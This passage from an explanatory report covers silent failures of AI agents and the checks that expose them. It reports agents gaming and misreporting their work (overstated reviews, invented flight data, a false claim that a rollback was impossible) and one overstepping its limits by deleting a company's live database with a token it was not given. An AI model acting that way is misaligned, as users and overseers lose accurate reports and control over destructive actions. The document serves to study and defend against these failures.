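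A person reading the assistant's output was the most likely to notice a failure. Typical complaints were that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis had not arrived. The automated tests checked the software against its developers' expectations, so a wrong expectation in the code was often in the tests too. A reader compares the output with what they wanted, and doesn't need to know which part could break. Wu reviewed 15 past incidents and found that the existing audit would have fully caught none of them, and that in 12 cases it had no check of the relevant kind.

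This comparison is somewhat unfair to the tests, because the faults they caught never became silent incidents. Wu also set aside half an hour a week to read the output, and read it unusually carefully. The experiments on complacency suggest that most people would not keep this up, especially if the assistant seldom made mistakes.

### The right result by the wrong procedure

An agent can also leave the database in the correct state after skipping a required step or telling the customer something untrue. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this "corrupt success". A check of the database's final state can't detect it.

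Three models attempted the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and GPT-5 judged each conversation. A successful run still counted as a success only if the agent followed company policy, described that policy correctly, did what it said it had done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions.

| Model | Retail: all successes | Retail: proper successes | Airline: all successes | Airline: proper successes |
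|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were therefore corrupt. On retail tasks, Mistral scored higher than Kimi by the usual measure but lower once procedure counted. In the airline runs that Cao and colleagues examined by hand, GPT-5's most common fault was breaking a policy, Kimi's was misstating one, and Mistral's was reporting false data, such as invented flight details.

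The headline range mixes serious and minor violations, since a single misquoted rule disqualifies a run just as a forbidden action does. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 corrupt airline successes by hand and confirmed about 95% of them. They didn't hand-check the runs that the judge had passed, so the judge may have missed some violations.

Corrupt success still matters to anyone who uses past results to decide what to delegate. Suppose an agent issues refunds without checking whether the customer is entitled to one. If nearly all the customers who ask are entitled, the agent's record will look excellent. But it will also refund the first customer who isn't entitled, and the company couldn't have predicted that from the record.

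### What is known about the strongest models

Kaynar and colleagues tested small or inexpensive models, and Advani tested models that are now roughly a year old. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested more recent ones, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They asked each agent to review a set of files, for example in a security audit of a billing service, and then report how it had done the review. All the files fitted within the amount of text the model could handle, and all the tools worked.

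The researchers then searched the log of tool calls for text from each file. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as read if the log contained even one line unique to that file. The table gives results for four of the twelve models, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Read from every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
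| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Across all twelve models, 67.9% of reviews were incomplete, and 80.4% of the incomplete ones misled the reader by presenting the work as complete or not mentioning the gap. Opus 5 had the lowest share of misleading reviews among its incomplete ones, at 59%. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more likely to disclose a gap. Letting agents hand part of the work to other agents made reviews more complete, but those that were still incomplete were at least as misleading.

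Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had read from every file.

These rates are probably higher than a typical user would see. Smyth and colleagues chose large, scattered sets of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports that coding agents had given to developers during ordinary work, and 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. They also examined separate cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. Some of those errors were minor, such as a miscount of pending tasks, while others misled the user about the main result. In one case the agent merged a set of changes, passed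 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the changes to the wrong copy of the project.

The companies' own figures are more favourable but harder to compare. According to Digital Applied (2026), a blog that cites Anthropic's documentation, Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of tests, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. Yet Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of Smyth's 100 runs. Both figures can be right, because an agent may describe its code accurately and still overstate how much it has read. A low rate of false reports on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on another.

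OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That category covers more than false reports of success, so honest reporting could have improved by more or less than this. Progress has been uneven. Anthropic says its Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often follows instructions to make knowingly false statements.

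### Why agents claim success

Smyth and colleagues suspect that agents falsely report success because of how companies train them. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader mainly sees the final report, a claim of complete work may score higher than an admission that part is missing. On a long and tedious task, making the claim also takes much less work than completing the task. They note that OpenAI blamed this kind of grading for false claims by an earlier model, o3.

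Smyth and colleagues also offer a second version of the training explanation. If training tasks were so easy that models nearly always did the work they reported, training would not have taught them to distinguish doing the work from reporting it. The remedy for the first version is graders that compare the report with the record of the work, and the remedy for the second is training tasks that models often leave unfinished. They did not test either version.

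OpenAI tried to correct o3 by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came later, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. This suggests that such training may not prevent misleading reports on unfinished work, but the evidence is not decisive. A long task that an agent could have finished differs from an impossible one, and nobody has measured how GPT-5.6 would have behaved without such training.

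Kaynar's instruction to be honest helps to separate the possible causes. It more than halved fabrication when the agent was refused permission and received a clear error message. At least some of these agents could have reported the failure but gave an answer instead, which is consistent with training that rewards answers over admissions of failure. The same instruction did not help when the data was partial, presumably because the agents did not know that anything was missing. Error-free tool output is the better explanation for those runs, and it also fits Kraishan's finding that agents notice explicit errors far more often than wrong values.

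Error-free output can't explain the file reviews, though, because no tool failed there. The agent's own log listed the files it had opened, so it only had to compare that list with the files it was supposed to review. A weak habit of checking may account for part of this. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's documentation on an earlier Mythos model, describes the model skipping checks that took almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. But this habit may also come from training, if graders gave no credit for checking.

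The causes and remedies therefore seem to differ by case. Better training could make an agent report that it skipped a file, but it would help less when a tool returns half a table with no sign that the rest exists. In that case, the simplest remedy may be to make the tool also return the number of rows in the full table.

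## Checks that make silent failures visible

To expose a silent failure, a check needs evidence that the failing system did not produce. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor lacked such evidence when it recalculated a sales total from the same incomplete rows the agent had used. The company's bank deposits, or a separate count of the rows in the table, could have shown that data was missing.

### Reading back what was written

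The most direct check on an action is to look up its effect. After an agent updates an invoice, the harness can fetch the invoice from the database and compare it with what the agent was supposed to write. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) explains why the tool's reply is not enough. A payment can go through after the agent has stopped waiting for a reply, and if the agent then retries, it pays twice. A tool can also report success after doing only part of the work.

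Their harness tests a postcondition, a statement that must be true of the database if the action worked. For the invoice, the postcondition has three parts:

row exists, **and** its invoice number is the intended one, **and** its amount is the intended one

A test that checks only whether the row exists would approve an invoice with a blank amount. The test can return "true", "false" or "unknown". "Unknown" is needed because some databases take time to show an update to every reader, so an early read may find the old record. If the result is unknown, the harness waits and then tests again. If it is false, the harness repeats the action with a key that lets the receiving system recognise and discard a duplicate.

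In a simulation, an agent had to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message. When tool faults were frequent, an agent that just retried duplicated an action in 72% of runs, compared with 20% for an agent whose harness checked before retrying. Each figure comes from only 25 runs. Every run with the checking harness counted as a success by the study's own measure, including those with duplicates. A read-back check detects only the errors its author thought to test for, and the postcondition given for this task covers the account's status and activation time but not the number of messages.

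### Reconciling totals

When an agent only looks up information, it makes no changes that the harness could read back to verify. But figures from different queries often have to agree, so the harness can check them against each other. The simplest such check compares the number of records the agent received with the total the database reports.

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, built a harness called SilentGuard around such comparisons. They first sent plausible but mistaken requests to 15 public research APIs, and 11 of them failed silently on at least one. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count with a success status code. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, reported 2,921,148 records when the correct count was 4,225. Three APIs dropped a filter whose value contained a typo. Six of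 the 14 that could be tested for page limits returned fewer records than requested, with no error.

SilentGuard's main check is an invariant. Suppose 120 records in a catalogue describe tumour samples (condition A), and an agent asks how many of those samples also passed quality control (condition B). Each of the 120 either passed or did not, so

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose 120 samples match filter A, and 45 of them passed, which is what filter B selects. A working API returns 45 for "A and B", 75 for "A and not B", and 120 for "A". If the API ignores filter B, it returns 120 for each of the first two queries. Either result looks reasonable on its own, but their sum is 240 instead of 120, which exposes the fault. SilentGuard sends the extra queries itself, repeats the test for every condition in the request, and rechecks a failed result once before acting on it.

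All three counts come from the API under test, so the evidence is not fully independent. The check catches an ignored filter because the counts then don't add up, but it misses faults that change the counts without breaking the sum. For example, an API that matches "batch 1" to every name that starts that way, including "batch 10", might return 50 and 70, which still add up to 120.

The invariant can also fail when the agent's count is right. An API that ignores the word "not" returns 45 for both queries, a sum of 90. Records with no quality-control entry may belong to neither group, and the totals in a live database can change between queries. The invariant held on all 25 live queries that Dip and colleagues tried, but that is too few to show how often such problems arise.

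### Evidence, permission and enforcement

Dip and colleagues tested what agents do with a failed check. They asked seven open-weight models to count how many of the 400 invented records in a catalogue met two or three conditions. The catalogue had one of six silent faults, which recurred on every call.

| What the agent received | Wrong answers with a fault | Range across models | Correct answers without a fault |
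|---|---|---|---|
| The count, with no check | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| The count and a warning that it had failed a check | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| The count, the warning and permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
| No count, because SilentGuard withheld it | 1.7% | 0–4% | 84.9% |

The study separates three ingredients: evidence that the count is wrong, permission to abstain, and enforcement by the harness.

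Blocking whatever an AI judge rejected substantially reduced wrong answers only when the judge could see the extra counts. When it could see them, agents answered wrongly in 6.1% of faulty runs if the harness blocked rejected results, and in 71.2% if the judge's verdict was only advice. When it couldn't, the rates were 70.8% with blocking and 71.7% with advice.

The agents noticed the warnings. Their average stated confidence was 1.00 in fault-free runs and 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Yet in a test with an earlier version of the check, they reported the suspect count in 64.4% of warned runs. Permission to abstain made a large difference, which suggests many agents gave a number because the task seemed to require one. Without a warning, the same permission left wrong answers at 73.3%.

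Enforcing the check made the result depend much less on the model. SilentGuard removes the suspect count and accepts only counts that pass the check. Removing the count matters because one model still answered wrongly in 24.8% of runs when the harness rejected a suspect count but left it visible. Agents sometimes kept trying other queries until one passed.

Three versions of GPT-5.6 also needed enforcement. They gave wrong answers in 70.2% of faulty runs without a check and in 0.5% with SilentGuard. GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong most often without a check, at 89.4%, but a warning with permission to abstain reduced this to 2.3%. The same warning and permission left the other two versions wrong in 36% and 45% of runs, so a warning that works for one model may fail for a closely related one.

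#### The price in unanswered tasks

SilentGuard mostly avoids wrong answers by giving none. When there was a fault, 95.8% of its runs ended without a count, and the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. If a quarter of tasks meet a fault, the published rates imply roughly these results:

| Per 1,000 tasks | No check | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 680 | 645 |
| Wrong | 220 | 20 |
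| Unanswered | 100 | 335 |

SilentGuard therefore prevents about 200 wrong answers but loses about 35 correct ones. This is worthwhile if someone can find the missing answers another way, but not if a late answer is as harmful as a wrong one.

#### Limits of the test

The 1.7% applies to faults that the count check could detect. Dip and colleagues wrote six more fault types after finalising the design and ran the harness on them without a model. The harness let through wrong counts in 24.5% of cases, compared with 61.1% without a check. The experiments also concern searches. Refunds and bookings have no such sum, so they need a read-back check instead.

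SilentGuard did less well when a fault disappeared after one call. In another benchmark, agents completed 47.6% of such tasks with SilentGuard and 60.4% when the harness sent every call twice. But sending every call twice is dangerous when calls have effects, such as making a booking or payment or sending a message. It repeated such actions an average of 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard.

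On nine real APIs, the open-weight models worked from documentation in which the researchers had changed one filter name. SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%, but little of that reduction came from the count check. A much simpler check, which compares each request with the API's published list of parameters and rejects unknown ones, did just as well alone. It also raised correct answers from 3.5% to about 70%. The rejection made the failure visible before the agent had a wrong number to report, and usually showed the agent which parameters were valid.

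The parameter check can't help when a parameter's name is valid but its value is not. When the documentation for one API gave the wrong date format, every answer with the parameter check alone was wrong. SilentGuard also changes a filter's value to see whether the count changes. This reduced wrong answers to 20%, but only 2.9% of its answers were correct.

### Recomputing by another route

A harness could avoid leaving so many tasks unanswered by working out the suspect count in another way. Dip and colleagues tried this too. On the faults they had designed it for, recounting produced the correct answer in 57.3% of runs. The six new fault types gave a different picture:

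| Results on 216 tasks with new faults | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 84 | 132 | 0 |
| Withhold a suspect count | 41 | 53 | 122 |
| Recount and release | 79 | 102 | 35 |

Of the wrong counts, 49 were repairs the harness had marked as verified, so a user could not have told them apart from correct ones. One fault made part of the database unavailable. In the 36 tasks with that fault, recounting gave 34 wrong answers, compared with 20 without any check, probably because the new route led to the same incomplete data.

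Recomputing a result is a sound check only if the second computation does not share the first one's fault, as when ByteDance repeats a calculation on different machines. Even then, a disagreement shows that one of the results is wrong but not which one, so it is a good reason to withhold the answer but not to trust the second result in its place.

### Why alarms mislead when failures are rare

Many tasks have no exact invariant, so companies use judges and other detectors that sometimes flag sound work. The judge with access to SilentGuard's extra counts flagged 82.4% of faulty runs and 13.9% of clean ones. The usefulness of its alarms depends on what share of runs are faulty.

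| Per 1,000 runs | A quarter are faulty | One in a hundred is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 250 | 10 |
| Faulty runs flagged | 206 | 8 |
| Clean runs flagged | 104 | 138 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 66% | 6% |

The judge is equally good in both columns. In general, if *p* is the share of runs that are faulty, *s* the share of faulty runs flagged and *a* the share of clean runs flagged, then

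share of alarms that are right = *s* × *p* / [*s* × *p* + *a* × (1 − *p*)]

If one run in a hundred is faulty, a reviewer would see about 17 false alarms for every real one, and might well start dismissing them all. For half of the alarms to be correct, the judge could flag at most about 0.8% of clean runs. A harness that blocked every flagged run would interrupt 138 clean runs to stop 8 faulty ones. SilentGuard therefore withholds a result only when an exact check fails, and issues a warning when the failed check is a pattern learned from examples.

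Test results often hide this problem because the test sets contain so many failures. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif tested a detector on a set of runs, 87% of which had failed. It caught 63% of the failures and flagged 10% of the successful runs, so about 98% of its alarms were right. At those rates, only 25% of its alarms would be right if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did.

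#### What failure detectors learn

A detector can also score well by using patterns that have little to do with the failure itself. Naagarajan and Streif found that transcript length alone predicted failure in airline tasks with an AUROC of 0.74, because agents tended to work longer before giving up. In retail tasks, failed runs were a little shorter than successful ones, so the same measure gave 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. A detector that learned from airline runs to treat long transcripts as failures would therefore not work on retail runs.

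Other monitors are meant to identify the step where a run went wrong. On three sets of customer-service runs, a rule that always picked the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. To find out why, Naagarajan and Streif replayed failed runs and looked for an action after which the correct result could no longer be reached. They found such an action in only 66 of a larger set of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent had given up, and the labelling rule marked the point where it did so as the decisive step, usually at the end of the run. The last-step rule did little better than chance on the failures with a confirmed harmful step.

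A fair test should therefore report how far a detector beats such rules. By that standard, the most useful signal was the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes before each action. Comparing them with those from successful runs gave an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.64 for run length. The activation score fell to 0.62 when the researchers kept only failures with no tool error. The main tests used a small Llama model, and the method requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model usually doesn't have. A model's written reasoning is easier to obtain but is becoming a less dependable check, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

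Naagarajan and Streif recommend using a detector to rank runs for human review. This is useful even when most alarms are false. If 1% of runs fail and 6% of alarms are right, a reviewer will find about six failures in 100 flagged runs, compared with about one in 100 random runs.

### Confirmation by the person affected

People often know something about their own affairs that no record contains. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, surveyed patients at three American health systems that let them read their doctors' notes. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note and answered the questions, 21.1% said they had found a mistake, and 42.3% of those called it serious. A pianist who had gone to the doctor about a painful hand found a note that recorded no such complaint. Others found another patient's history in their notes, or the wrong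 eye listed for surgery.

The survey recorded what patients perceived as mistakes, and nobody checked their reports against other evidence. Only 21.7% of the people invited responded, and those who had found a mistake may have been more likely to respond. The survey therefore can't establish how often notes are wrong, but it shows that patients can find errors that the people who wrote the notes missed.

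This check works unevenly. Among patients with a master's degree or doctorate, 25.6% reported a mistake, compared with 12.0% of those with no education beyond high school. There is little reason to think the second group's notes contained half as many mistakes. Patients who had read at least four notes were also far more likely to report a mistake than those who had read one. An organisation that relies on complaints will therefore correct more errors for people who have the time and confidence to look.

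Confirmation also requires something to check besides the agent's own message, such as the phone connection that Advani's simulated telecom customers could test.

### Random audits

Alarms and complaints miss the failures that nobody noticed, so a manager who wants to estimate how many there are has to recheck a random sample of finished tasks.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes audits of this kind for AI companies that use AI in their own research. For a random selection of AI-generated work, a company would record whether a person reviewed it, what defects it contained, and whether someone found each defect during review, before release or after release. Knowing when defects were found lets the company compare detection delays with recovery windows and decide how often to audit.

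Ordinary review can also make up for a weak detector. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 reached it by adding ordinary review. With perfect flagging, the numbers were 21 and 27. Adding ordinary review to the weaker detector therefore helped more jurisdictions reach the target than perfecting the detector did. The detection and correction rates are assumptions, so the comparison is more informative than the exact numbers.

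### Planted errors

Planting known errors in the work that reviewers check shows whether they would recognise a failure, while an audit estimates how many failures got through. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, they probably catch about 70% of similar real ones. If they also found 35 real errors, the true total is around 35 / 0.7 = 50, and about 15 remain.

Airports have long used this method to test baggage screeners, because real weapons are too rare to show who would miss one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how software inserts pre-recorded images of bombs, guns and knives into some of the X-ray pictures. Many countries require this, and airports use the results to identify screeners who miss too much. The images are also meant to improve detection, presumably in part because giving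 screeners something to find could counter the complacency that sets in when a system rarely fails. But some images look unrealistic, and screeners who learn to recognize the fakes may not get better at detecting real bombs.

Planted errors can test automated reviewers too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the improvement came from combining different systems.

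Even so, the systems tended to miss the same errors. If the 11 listed systems had missed errors independently, about one error in 6,500 would have escaped all of them. Instead, seven in 100 did, and all seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. One of the deleted passages was a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Omissions are hard to find because what remains looks complete, as it does when half a table of sales data is missing.

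A reviewer can also catch more planted errors by raising more objections. The best system caught 71 but made 512 comments, and Litvak didn't measure how many of the other comments were false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which tests an AI checker on published AI papers, measures misses and false alarms separately. The researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers to see how many the checker would miss, and went through 316 problems it had flagged in 60 other papers to see how many were real. Predicting how useful the alarms will be requires both numbers and the failure rate.

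Planting errors can also show how much checking is enough. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked short financial briefs, some of which contained one planted wrong figure. Each brief gave three figures for each of three companies, and the reviewer could look up lines in the companies' official statements. With one lookup it caught a third of the errors, and with nine it caught all of them. Early lookups caught more errors than later ones, partly because the reviewer tended to choose suspicious lines. Because the statements did not come from the AI that wrote the brief, each lookup added evidence that rereading the brief would not have provided.

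The accuracy of an estimate from planted errors depends on how closely they resemble real ones. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly all the errors, and the harder set may not match the mistakes psychologists make. Correcting for each type of error separately helps, but it fails for any type that reviewers never catch, because a detection rate of zero is consistent with any number of real errors. To learn about those errors, a company has to wait for an audit with better evidence or for the harm to appear.

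## Making actions reversible

Checks reduce harm by shortening the detection delay. Designers can also lengthen the recovery window by keeping the earlier state or delaying an action's effect, and they can shorten the repair by preparing it in advance. Incidents in which systems deleted data are a good test of these designs because the owners usually noticed within minutes or hours, so how much they lost depended on recovery.

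### Keeping the earlier state

Version history saves a record each time a file changes, so the file's owner can return to an earlier version. It can't restore anything it doesn't record. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) had a scripted agent damage a project folder, then tried to restore it with Git, the usual version-control program for software. Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences, because it ignores files it wasn't already tracking, and the interrupted work could not continue in any of 15 trials. A more thorough clean-up removed the extra files but didn't restore a changed file permission, and work resumed in 12 of the 15 trials. An agent can also delete the version history along with the files if both are in the same folder.

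Soft deletion hides an item and erases it only after a delay, as when a mail service empties its spam folder after 30 days. Soft deletion protects data only if every way of deleting it includes the delay, as the small company PocketOS discovered in April 2026.

#### Nine seconds and a lost weekend

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how a programming agent deleted the company's live database. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the tool Cursor, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the database's storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds, and Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within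 ten minutes.

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the central facts. People normally deleted volumes through Railway's website, which gave them 48 hours to change their mind, but the agent used the API, which deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, calls such cases failures of tools rather than agents. Madden writes for a company that sells database tools, and the agent did use a token that nobody had given it for this task. But the same mistake would have done little harm if the API had already had the delay.

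Crane believed the backups were gone too because, according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes them. PocketOS therefore went back to a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The data had survived in the separate "disaster backups" that Railway keeps at another site. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. By 27 April, three days after the deletion, Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Good Morning America (2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both said the restoration took 30 minutes from the time they made contact. They must mean a later contact than Crane's first public message, since Crane was still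 waiting for an answer more than 30 hours after the deletion. Detection took about ten minutes and the technical repair took half an hour. Most of the damage came from the time in between, when PocketOS did not know that a usable copy existed.

In a similar incident earlier, in July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent on the programming platform Replit had deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked. An owner who believed the agent would have lost data that could be restored, so information about recovery should come from the platform's records, not from the agent that caused the loss.

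#### Backups the agent cannot reach

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. Likewise, it protects against a provider's mistakes only if those mistakes can't delete it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the systems of a fund that managed $124 billion. The fund had copies in more than one region, but these did not help because they were all under the same account. The fund recovered its data from a backup with another company.

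Backups also fail when nobody has tested the restoration. In a 2026 support thread, *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, Railway's staff confirmed that a customer's backups were intact, but each attempt to restore them created a volume that never connected to the database, and the system then removed it. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer, docrocket-mad, reported deleting a group of tables inside a live database. A delay on deleting volumes doesn't help in that case, because the volume still exists.

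In October 2026, a Swedish production company lost the finished edit of a reality series weeks before its premiere. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, relayed a newspaper report in which unnamed sources blamed an AI agent. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error and no AI involvement. TV4's programme director said that a backup had failed. The investigation was the broadcaster's own, but the failed backup would have prevented recovery whether a person or an AI agent deleted the edit. The raw footage survived, so the producers could compensate for the loss by editing the series again, and the premiere moved from November to 2027.

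### Delaying or limiting the effect

Other designs let people catch mistakes before anything needs restoring. In a dry run, a program lists what it would do without doing it. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a case where this might have helped, since renumbering pages should not involve deleting files. A dry run fails if nobody reads the list, or if the data change before the real run.

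In staging, the system saves the proposed changes, a person or program checks them, and the system then carries out exactly those changes. A holding period adds a delay between approval and execution, so anyone who notices an error can still cancel an action that can't be undone later, such as sending an email. The delay doesn't help if the error shows no sign during that time, and some actions, such as a warning about a gas leak, can't wait.

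A small first batch limits the damage from errors that affect nearly every case, but it often misses rare ones. A limit on the amount or rate of actions works even if nobody recognises the error. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds in September 2026. The claim comes from the developer's Reddit post, which is now deleted. If it is accurate, the agent deleted about 470 files a second, too fast for a person to intervene. A limit of 100 files a minute would have kept the total below 200 in that time.

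A limit on deletions has to count files, not commands, because one command can delete a whole folder. Chen and colleagues tested a clean-up command that stayed inside the folder where the agent had permission to work, so a rule restricting it to that folder would have allowed the command. Their system, Cordon, collected the deletions without carrying them out, found more than its limit allowed, and cancelled them all. Such a limit doesn't catch slow errors, though, because an agent that wrongly deletes 50 files a day could stay under it for months.

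### Transactions and sagas

A half-finished job can be worse than one that never started. To move $40 from a shop's account to a customer's, a bank's database has to lower one balance and raise the other. Databases group such changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the computer crashes between the two changes, the database reads a log when it restarts and undoes the first. Once every change is in place, the database "commits" the transaction, which makes it permanent.

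Transactions protect against incomplete work but not incorrect work. If the agent names the wrong customer, its changes still succeed and the transaction commits. A transaction also covers only the database that runs it, so it can't recall an email or cancel a booking with another company.

In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas for jobs that were too long to run as one transaction. A saga divides the job into steps, *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, each of which commits separately and has a compensating step, *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on. If the step after *T*ₖ fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order:

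*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₖ, *C*ₖ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a holiday and then emails a confirmation. If the agent has reserved a hotel and a car and the flight booking fails, the saga cancels the car and then the hotel. The hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and other people may see the reservations before they are cancelled. A compensating step can also fail. The main limitation is that a saga compensates only after something detects a failure, so a flight booked for the wrong date would go through.

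#### Why irreversible steps should come last

Nothing compensates fully for a confirmation email that someone has read. Suppose that each of the three bookings visibly fails 5% of the time, independently of the others. If the agent sends the email first, the chance that at least one booking then fails is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

About one email in seven would announce a trip that the agent could not fully book. The agent can prevent this by sending the email last, because a failed booking then cancels the email too.

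When a job has two irreversible steps, the agent should start with the one that has the lower expected harm. The expected harm of starting with step A is the chance that step B then fails multiplied by the harm of having done A alone. Suppose a non-refundable $500 deposit payment fails 5% of the time, an email fails 0.1% of the time, and an email about an unpaid deposit does $20 of harm. Paying first has an expected harm of $500 × 0.001, or 50 cents, and emailing first has an expected harm of $20 × 0.05, or a dollar, so the agent should pay first. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that software layered on top of the tools can't eliminate this risk. Eliminating it would require both services to let the agent reserve an action and confirm it later.

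### One thousand refunds

Suppose a shop recalls a product and owes 1,000 customers an average of $40 each, or $40,000 altogether. The payment provider's API takes amounts in dollars, but the agent gives them in cents, so it requests $4,000 for a $40 refund. Each request is valid, so if the agent sends all 1,000 at once and the shop's account has enough money, the provider pays out $4 million and returns 1,000 confirmations. The shop then has to ask its customers to send the money back.

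With staging, the agent lists the 1,000 proposed refunds in a table without sending them. Ordinary code adds up the amounts and compares the total with the $40,000 that the accounts department calculated from the original orders. The two figures differ by a factor of 100, so the shop corrects the table before any money moves. A limit of $100 per refund would also have caught the error.

The total can match even though the refunds are wrong. Perhaps a setting makes the provider issue store credit when customers were due money. The shop therefore releases ten refunds and checks how they arrived, so the setting affects ten customers and not 1,000. If an error affects a share *q* of refunds, the chance that a random batch of ten includes at least one is

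1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰

A trial batch of ten refunds has an 89% chance of including at least one case of an error that affects a fifth of refunds, but only about a 10% chance for an error that affects 1%. The batch should be random or deliberately include unusual orders, since the first ten in a list may all be alike.

The other 990 refunds are then held for 24 hours, and each customer receives a message stating the amount. A customer who expected $70 but is due to receive $10 can object before the refund is issued. The messages go out after the total is checked, because emails mistakenly promising $4,000 to each of 990 customers could not be recalled.

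The table compares the two approaches for five possible errors.

| Error | All 1,000 at once | Total, batch of ten and 24-hour hold |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives amounts in cents | $3.96 million overpaid | The total doesn't match, so no money moves |
| The provider issues store credit | 1,000 customers affected | The first batch exposes it after 10 |
| 20 pairs of customers get each other's amounts | 40 wrong refunds | The total matches. The batch has about a one-in-three chance of including one, and some customers may object during the hold |
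| 10 customers already had a refund by phone, which the accounts omit | $400 overpaid | The total matches, and the customers have little reason to object |
| 20 confirmations get lost and the agent pays again | $800 overpaid | Most of the duplicates go out, because they arise only on release |

The staged design stops the two errors that affect everyone. It is much weaker against the phone refunds, because the agent's table and the accounts are missing the same information. The duplicate payments need a different safeguard, such as a unique key for each refund or a read-back check before the agent tries again. The design also makes every customer wait an extra day, which is a minor delay for refunds but might be too long for wages.

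### Undo for AI agents

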